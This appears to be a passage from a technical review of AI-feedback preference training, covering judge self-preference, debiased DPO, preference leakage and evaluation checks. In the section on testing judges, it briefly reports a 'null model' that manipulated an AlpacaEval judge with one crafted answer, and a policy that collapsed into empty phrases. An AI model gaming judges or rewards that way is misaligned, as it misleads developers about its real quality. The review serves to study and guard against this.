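### Judges that favour their own answers

LLM judges also tend to rate their own writing highly. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4o both wrote the teacher answers and scored them, so Tsai and colleagues accepted a smaller score gap when the policy's answer beat the teacher's. They had to guess how much smaller to make it, because the scores alone cannot distinguish better answers from the judge's bias toward its own writing.

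Self-preference matters most when the candidates come from different models. In Self-Rewarding, the policy wrote all four candidates, so a preference for its own style would raise all four scores and barely change their order. In DNO, GPT-4o's answer was the chosen one in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. Any favouritism would affect which pairs entered training and teach the policy to write like GPT-4o.

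### Correcting the labels with a few human ones

A length penalty works only for a bias that someone has already identified. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose a more general correction called debiased DPO. It needs a large set of pairs with AI labels and a small set that both people and the AI judge have labelled. With L for the average DPO loss on a set of pairs, training minimises

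```
L(large set, AI labels)  −  [ L(small set, AI labels) − L(small set, human labels) ]
```

The bracket estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and the formula subtracts that estimate. A pair adds nothing to the bracket when the judge and the human agree. Suppose instead that the judge prefers answer a, the human prefers b, and the policy's implied reward gap in favour of a is z = 1. The DPO loss is 0.31 with the judge's label and 1.31 with the human's, so the pair contributes −1 to the bracket, or −z in general. Subtracting this adds z to the loss, so training lowers z and moves the policy towards b.

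That push never weakens, unlike the ordinary DPO update, which fades as the policy learns a pair. A policy flexible enough to memorise the disputed pairs could keep lowering its loss on them without limit. Xia and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, but in practice the risk is a reason to keep training short and to watch the loss on held-out human-labelled pairs.

The small set should contain the same kind of answers as the large one. If it does not, each human-labelled pair needs a weight equal to how much more likely the large set's source was to write those two answers:

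```
w = [ s(a) / h(a) ] · [ s(b) / h(b) ]
```

Here s is the model that wrote the large set and h is the model that wrote the small one. For long answers these ratios can be enormous or close to zero, so a few pairs may dominate the correction. It is safer to have people label answers sampled from the policy, which makes every weight 1. In a loop, the answers change each round, so a human set from the first round gradually stops matching them. Either people label some new pairs each round or the weights have to correct for the mismatch. Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO only on a single round.

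Their theorem limits how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall short of the best policy's. Leaving out constants, the limit is

```
1/(β·ε) · [ √(v/N)  +  √(v·ν/n)  +  √ν · (error in w) ]
```

N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, and n is the number of those that people also labelled. ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, v measures how flexible the policy is, and ε is a lower bound on the weights and on the probability the reference model gives to any answer. The second term shows that a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If ν is 0.25, 1,000 human labels make this term as small as 2,000 would with a judge that guesses at random (ν = 0.5).

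The formula cannot be used to estimate how many labels a real run needs, because a typical 300-token answer has a tiny probability under any language model, which makes 1/ε enormous. The theorem also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A second method from the same paper, debiased IPO, does not need that assumption but requires generating new answers throughout training.

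In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues created a bad judge by flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a small Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was the judge, and a 30-billion-parameter one stood in for people. The figures are win rates for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Task | SFT | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels correct |
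|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and correct labels when the errors were random, and about 60% when a real model made them. The 60% figure is the better guide because a judge's preference for long answers is a bias, not random noise. However, for that result, the model standing in for people also graded the test. The comparison also lacks a run trained on the human-labelled fifth alone, so it is unclear how much the AI labels contributed.

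### When the examiner shares the judge's taste

Biases that survive training can also go unnoticed in testing, because the language model that judges the test may share them. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, and it was also one of the two opponents. Changing the opponent to an older GPT-4 did not help much, since GPT-4o was still the test judge.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language-model judges inflate the scores of models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Each large model then judged the three fine-tuned models against one another on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

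The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both judges. If each of two students wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%. These are the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| How the examiner is related to the training data | Leakage score |
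|---|---|
| It wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative wrote them (such as GPT-4 Turbo examining GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| An older relative wrote them (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |
| It only labelled the pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The 24% usually cited from this work is for supervised fine-tuning on the examiner's own answers. In iterative DPO, the policy writes most of the answers and the judge only labels them, so the last row is a closer match. A loop with many teacher answers probably falls between the two. Li and colleagues trained on the labels only once, and several rounds could produce more leakage.

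The score also depends on which two models it compares. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen2.5 14B. A score near zero could mean that neither judge was biased towards its student, or that both had similar preferences. The second possibility matters when choosing an examiner, because a model from another company may still share the judge's preferences.

Leakage differs from self-preference because the judge is grading another model's writing. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges' accuracy was close to chance or below it. A small text classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did have recognisable styles. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5%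 to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

Asking GPT-4 to judge fairly does not stop it from favouring models trained on its own output. On human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from such a model, GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model more often than it wrongly opposed it, by 17.8 points. The gap was 18.3 points after a warning in the prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned first. Adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3, the only large improvement among the five methods tested.

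A judge used for testing can also fail far more completely. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng et al. (2025), a different group from the one behind MT-Bench, in which a "null model" scored 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 by answering every prompt with the same text, crafted to manipulate the judge. The length correction doesn't prevent this, since it adjusts only for differences in length. An ordinary policy is unlikely to find such a specialised answer, but policies do find simpler tricks, as in the training run that collapsed into empty phrases. A very high win rate is therefore evidence that the judge prefers the answers, and other tests are needed to show that they are good.

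### Checks for a finished run

One check is to grade the final policy with a model that had no part in training, preferably from a different developer and with no known overlap in training data. If the gain shrinks sharply, part of it was leakage or self-preference. Two such models are better than one, in case the first shares the training judge's preferences. This check will miss any bias that most language models share, such as a preference for long answers.

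**Win rates at matched length.** One check for length bias is to compare the policy with its starting model only on prompts where their answers are of similar length, say within 10%. If the policy's gain disappears on these prompts, it came from length. The length-controlled win rate estimates the same thing by regression, but that estimate is doubtful for very long answers. If 150 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts qualify, the matched-length win rate has a standard error of about four points. If hardly any qualify, the length of the policy's answers has changed too much for any correction to be trusted. It also helps to report the share of answers that hit the token limit.

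Held-out human comparisons are the only check that can expose a preference shared by all the LLM judges. The raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and none of them should have helped design the method. With 400 pairs the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split. People also favour longer answers, so the length comparison applies to their verdicts too. If the judge scores the same pairs, its disagreements with the raters will show the direction of its bias, and the human labels can be used to calibrate it.

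Running the same maths, coding and factual tests on the starting and final models, with answers that a program can check, shows whether the policy has become more pleasing but less capable. This happened to the RLHF Workflow runs with the highest chat scores. Results on small tests need careful interpretation. For example, the length penalty's gain of 1.9 points on HumanEval was three problems out of 164.

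Developers should repeat the whole loop, including the sampling of answers, with different random seeds, because a lucky run looks the same as a better recipe. In the DNO experiments, the test alone gives raw win rates a standard error of up to 1.9 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. If scores typically vary by three points from run to run, only a lead of about five points is convincing, even with three runs of each recipe. Developers should choose the learning rate, β and the checkpoint on prompts that are not in the test. Otherwise the reported score is partly the best of several attempts at the same test, and repeating the final run will not reveal the problem.

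## How the three recipes' gains compare

RLAIF, Self-Rewarding and RLHF Workflow each reported a large gain, but their experiments had very little in common:

| | RLAIF | Self-Rewarding | RLHF Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | PaLM 2 L, an outside model, whose labels train a reward model | The policy itself | A fixed reward model |
| Where human judgment enters | People wrote the example summaries, and agreement with human labels decided the judge's prompt | People wrote and ranked the seed answers | People labelled about a third of the reward model's training pairs |
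| When the data change | Labels never, answers at every update | Every round, for two rounds | Every round, for three rounds |
| Training algorithm | REINFORCE | Iterative DPO | Iterative DPO |
| Base model | PaLM 2 XS | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B |
| Baseline | SFT model, and RLHF | SFT model, and the model after seed training (M1) | SFT model, and offline DPO |
| Who measured the gain | Human raters | GPT-4, and three of the researchers on 50 prompts | GPT-4 Turbo |
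| Headline gain | Preferred to SFT 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, level with RLHF | Raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate up from 9.9% to 20.4% | Length-controlled win rate of 31.3%, against 10.2% for SFT and 22.5% for offline DPO |

### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

Yuan and colleagues (Self-Rewarding) and Dong and colleagues (RLHF Workflow) both report beating the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-Rewarding scores 20.4% to GPT-4's 15.8%, and RLHF Workflow scores 31.3% to GPT-4's 30.2%. GPT-4's two scores differ because the first is a raw win rate and the second is length-controlled, so the 20.4% and 31.3% cannot be compared directly.

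Correcting for length can also lower a score. Dong and colleagues' model had a raw win rate of 45.4% and a length-controlled one of 37.2% under the grader configuration they thought agreed better with people. Self-Rewarding's final policy wrote answers more than twice as long as M1's, so correcting for length would probably have reduced its gain too.

RLAIF's percentages come from a different comparison, in which people chose between the trained policy's answer and its starting model's. The Bradley-Terry model can roughly convert win rates against a shared opponent into this kind of head-to-head percentage. Win rates of 9.9% and 20.4% against the same opponent imply a reward gap of about 0.84, so Self-Rewarding's final policy should beat M1 about 70% of the time. By the same calculation, RLHF Workflow's final policy should beat its SFT model 80% of the time and the offline DPO model 61% of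 the time. RLAIF's 71% on summaries then looks like a gain of similar size.

However, the conversion is too unreliable to rank the recipes. GPT-4 also compared Self-Rewarding's final policy directly with the SFT baseline, which was about as good as M1. The policy won 62.5% of the comparisons and lost 9.8%, which gives a win rate of 76% if ties count as half a win and 86% if they are excluded. The estimates for this one policy therefore range from 70% to 86%, which is wider than the gap between the recipes. RLAIF's 71% also fell to 59% when Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

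The gains also depend on the starting models. Llama 2 70B is much larger than Llama 3 8B but a generation older, and a weak starting policy has more room to improve. Even within one study, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. RLHF Workflow gained 21.1 points over SFT but only 8.8 over offline DPO.

### What each study isolates

RLAIF compared human labels with labels from PaLM 2 L, keeping the answer pairs, the reward-model training and the reinforcement learning the same. This is good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones on those tasks. The experiment did not test the effect of refreshing the labels, because each policy learned from one fixed set. Comparing direct-RLAIF with ordinary RLAIF does not isolate that effect either, since direct-RLAIF also removes the reward model and scores answers one at a time.

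RLHF Workflow does not isolate the effect of iteration, because its offline and iterative runs differed in prompts, answers, judge and number of epochs. Dong and colleagues also do not say how many Nectar pairs the offline run used, so readers cannot compare the amounts of data in the two runs.

The swap to UltraRM-13B is a cleaner experiment because only the judge changed. It lowered the score by 10.6 points, more than the 8.8-point gap between the iterative and offline runs.

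Self-Rewarding Language Models does not isolate the effect of the label source or of refreshing, because each round changed the answers, the judge and the amount of data together. Measuring the effect of refreshing would have required a run in which M1 answered and graded all the prompts at the start, followed by a single round of training on the resulting pairs. Yuan and colleagues ran neither this nor a loop with M1 as a fixed judge.

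Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate of what fresh data add, because its offline and online runs shared a starting model and a judge. The runs differed by five points on MATH, but the experiment covered only one 8-billion-parameter model and problems that a program can check.

Tang and colleagues also controlled the comparison well by using one simulated rater for all their data. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) attributes the online advantage they found largely to more diverse answers, but Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that it comes from the timing of the data instead.

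Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy and, with few exceptions, the same training settings. DP3O, which uses a reward model but no fresh answers, closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, so roughly half of the apparent benefit of iteration in that experiment came from better labels.

### When the judge also writes the examples

The gains of all three recipes are relative to an SFT model, so they depend on how good that model's training examples were. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by comparing two uses of GPT-4, judging the policy's answers and writing answers for the policy to copy.

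The team, from Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public set of ChatGPT conversations. They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways:

- **SFT only.** The base model learns to reproduce a teacher's answers to all the prompts.
- **SFT, then AI feedback.** The base model learns from the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other 90%, a judge compares one answer from the teacher with one from the new SFT model, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO at β = 0.05.

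Limiting SFT to 10% of the prompts hurt the feedback method little, because Llama 7B improved only slightly when SFT used all of them. The teacher was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, and the judge was GPT-4 or Claude. The judge also graded the final test, the original AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model beats an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

With GPT-3.5 as teacher and a stronger model as judge, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for nearly every base model. Only Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback gained much less. But SFT alone on the judge's own answers did as well or better for every base model. When the same model, GPT-4 or Claude, both wrote the examples and judged the pairs, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The researchers concluded that the gains came almost entirely because the teacher was weaker than the judge.

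The NeurIPS version of Sharma and colleagues' paper adds a test with PPO, which is closer to RLAIF's reinforcement learning. For Mistral 7B fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 answers, PPO with GPT-4 feedback added at most 3.4 points and DPO added 14.4. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers instead added roughly 20. The team had little computing power for the PPO runs and suspects this partly explains the small gain.

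The paper explains the result with a simulation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One policy copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other learns from 500,000 correctly labelled comparisons between the student's own answers. The policy that learns from comparisons improves but still finishes well behind the one that copies.

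The tilted policy from the DPO derivation shows why. It multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an excellent answer stays rare if the student almost never gives it. The best answers also rarely appear in the comparisons, so the reward model learns little about them. A smaller β would tilt the policy further but would also exploit the reward model's errors.

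The simulation also implies that feedback should do better when the student already gives some answers better than the teacher's. Repeated rounds could bring a student to that point. In Tsai and colleagues' version of DNO, which used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, the student's answers scored higher on average than GPT-4o's by the third round. Sharma and colleagues trained for only one round, so their results do not rule out a gain from iteration.

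Another of their experiments tested whether it matters whose answers the pairs contain. They trained each of two policies on its own preference data and on the other's:

| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model made a difference of more than 20 points, while changing the source of the answers made a difference of only 2.6, about the size of the noise. The smaller difference seems to be weak evidence against on-policy data, because the teacher probably wrote one answer in every pair under both conditions, so the swap changed only the other answer.

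### How far the result reaches

GPT-4 probably favoured SFT when it evaluated the models, because the SFT models had learned to copy its answers. *Preference Leakage* later found that evaluators favour such models much more than models trained only on the evaluator's labels. Using the same model as judge and evaluator helps the feedback method too, but less. The test also made no correction for length. An independent evaluator might therefore have found a smaller advantage for SFT, or none.

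The way Sharma and colleagues built the preference pairs may also have limited the feedback method's gains. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, it probably preferred its own answer in most pairs. Later work by He and colleagues found that always choosing another model's answers over the policy's can leave the policy worse than before training. Sharma and colleagues chose this design because it beat pairs made only of the SFT model's answers, but they did not try the mixtures that later worked better.

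They limit their claim to AI feedback for following instructions. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so human comparisons can still add a lot to an SFT model trained on human-written examples. For a language model, a comparison can cost more than an answer, because the judge has to read the prompt and both candidates. The experiments also left out harmlessness, which is what Anthropic first used AI labels for.

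The objection affects the three recipes differently. In RLAIF's summary task, the SFT model learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those 79% of the time. PaLM 2 L could probably have written better examples, and Lee and colleagues did not test how much of the gain over SFT would remain if the SFT model were trained on such examples. The objection does not affect their finding that AI and human labels work equally well, because the RLAIF and RLHF policies started from the same SFT model.

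Of the three recipes, RLHF Workflow relied most on stronger models. Its SFT data included ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 labelled most of the preference pairs used to train its reward model. Self-Rewarding relied on them least, because no stronger model graded its answers during training.

### Replies since 2024

The 2025 review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* takes the finding to imply that the benefits of RLAIF may come from better data and not from the reinforcement learning. Later experiments support the narrower claim that SFT brings a model towards the level of its examples, while preference pairs can take it beyond that level.

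Geng and colleagues showed this by removing every answer from UltraFeedback that came from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained two Llama models on what was left. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

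Training on copies of weaker models' answers clearly hurt performance, while learning from the contrast between those answers helped slightly. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for two other 8-billion-parameter models. SFT on a 4-billion-parameter model's answers lowered nearly all their scores, while preference training on the same data raised their scores overall.

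*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the full UltraFeedback dataset to compare SFT on the chosen answers with DPO. Mistral 7B's raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were both below 2% after SFT, compared with about 9% and 17% after DPO. These results are all consistent with Sharma and colleagues' claim that SFT is enough only when the teacher is about as strong as the judge, because the answers in these datasets came from much weaker models.

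Other recent work fits their claim. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small models, compares two versions of a larger model as sources of SFT answers, one with preference training and one without. Students trained on the preference-trained version's answers were always substantially better, and they kept this advantage after their own preference training. A model can therefore gain some of the benefit of preference training by copying the answers of a model that has had it. Mistral AI still ran the preference stage, so the company evidently considered it worthwhile.

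*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) added DPO to a model already fine-tuned on carefully chosen examples and had human assessors compare the two versions. The assessors leaned towards the DPO version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). The comparison used about 150 prompts, so it could easily have missed a gain of several points. None of these studies repeats the full 2024 design with current models and an independent examiner.

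### Choosing a recipe

When a strong outside model is available, the first step should be SFT on answers written by that model. This is the simplest step, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that it can provide most of the gain. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends starting with SFT when good expert data exist, and says that following it with reinforcement learning typically gives the best reported results if a reliable reward model can be trained.

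The outside model can then act as judge, as in RLAIF or online AI feedback. This is most likely to help when the policy already writes some answers as good as the outside model's, or when the goal is easier to judge than to demonstrate, such as applying a written principle about harm. To see whether the judging stage is worthwhile, developers can compare the result with the SFT model using a different evaluator.

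When no outside model is available, Self-Rewarding is the obvious candidate because it needs only a few thousand human-written answers and some human rankings. The evidence for it is strongest at 70 billion parameters. Smaller models' judgments were often close to chance, and their loops tended to stall. It therefore makes sense to use Self-Rewarding only if the policy's grades agree well with human rankings, and to stop after two or three rounds unless an outside check still shows progress.

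For a smaller policy, Geng and colleagues' method is probably a better first choice because it needs no judge. It pairs a small model's answers with those of an even smaller one. Generating the chosen answers took about 6% of the computation that Tülu 3's recipe needs for its responses, and the method avoids the roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o's scoring. However, nothing checks individual pairs, so the policy also learns any stylistic habit that separates the two models.

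Offline DPO is a good starting point for developers who already have good preference data. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), it is often easier to train and less compute-intensive than on-policy reinforcement learning, but the policy can learn only from the comparisons in the dataset. RLHF Workflow gets more out of the same data by training a reward model on it and using that model to label new answers. This works only if the reward model is accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' noisiest test, where they flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO. A few hundred human judgments on the policy's own answers would show whether the reward model is good enough.

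There is also an option between the two that takes less compute. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes sampling one batch of answers from the policy before training, labelling it, and mixing it with the existing pairs, so no judge has to run during training. Keeping the existing pairs may also make training safer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which relying too heavily on on-policy data made DPO unstable and caused large drops in performance.
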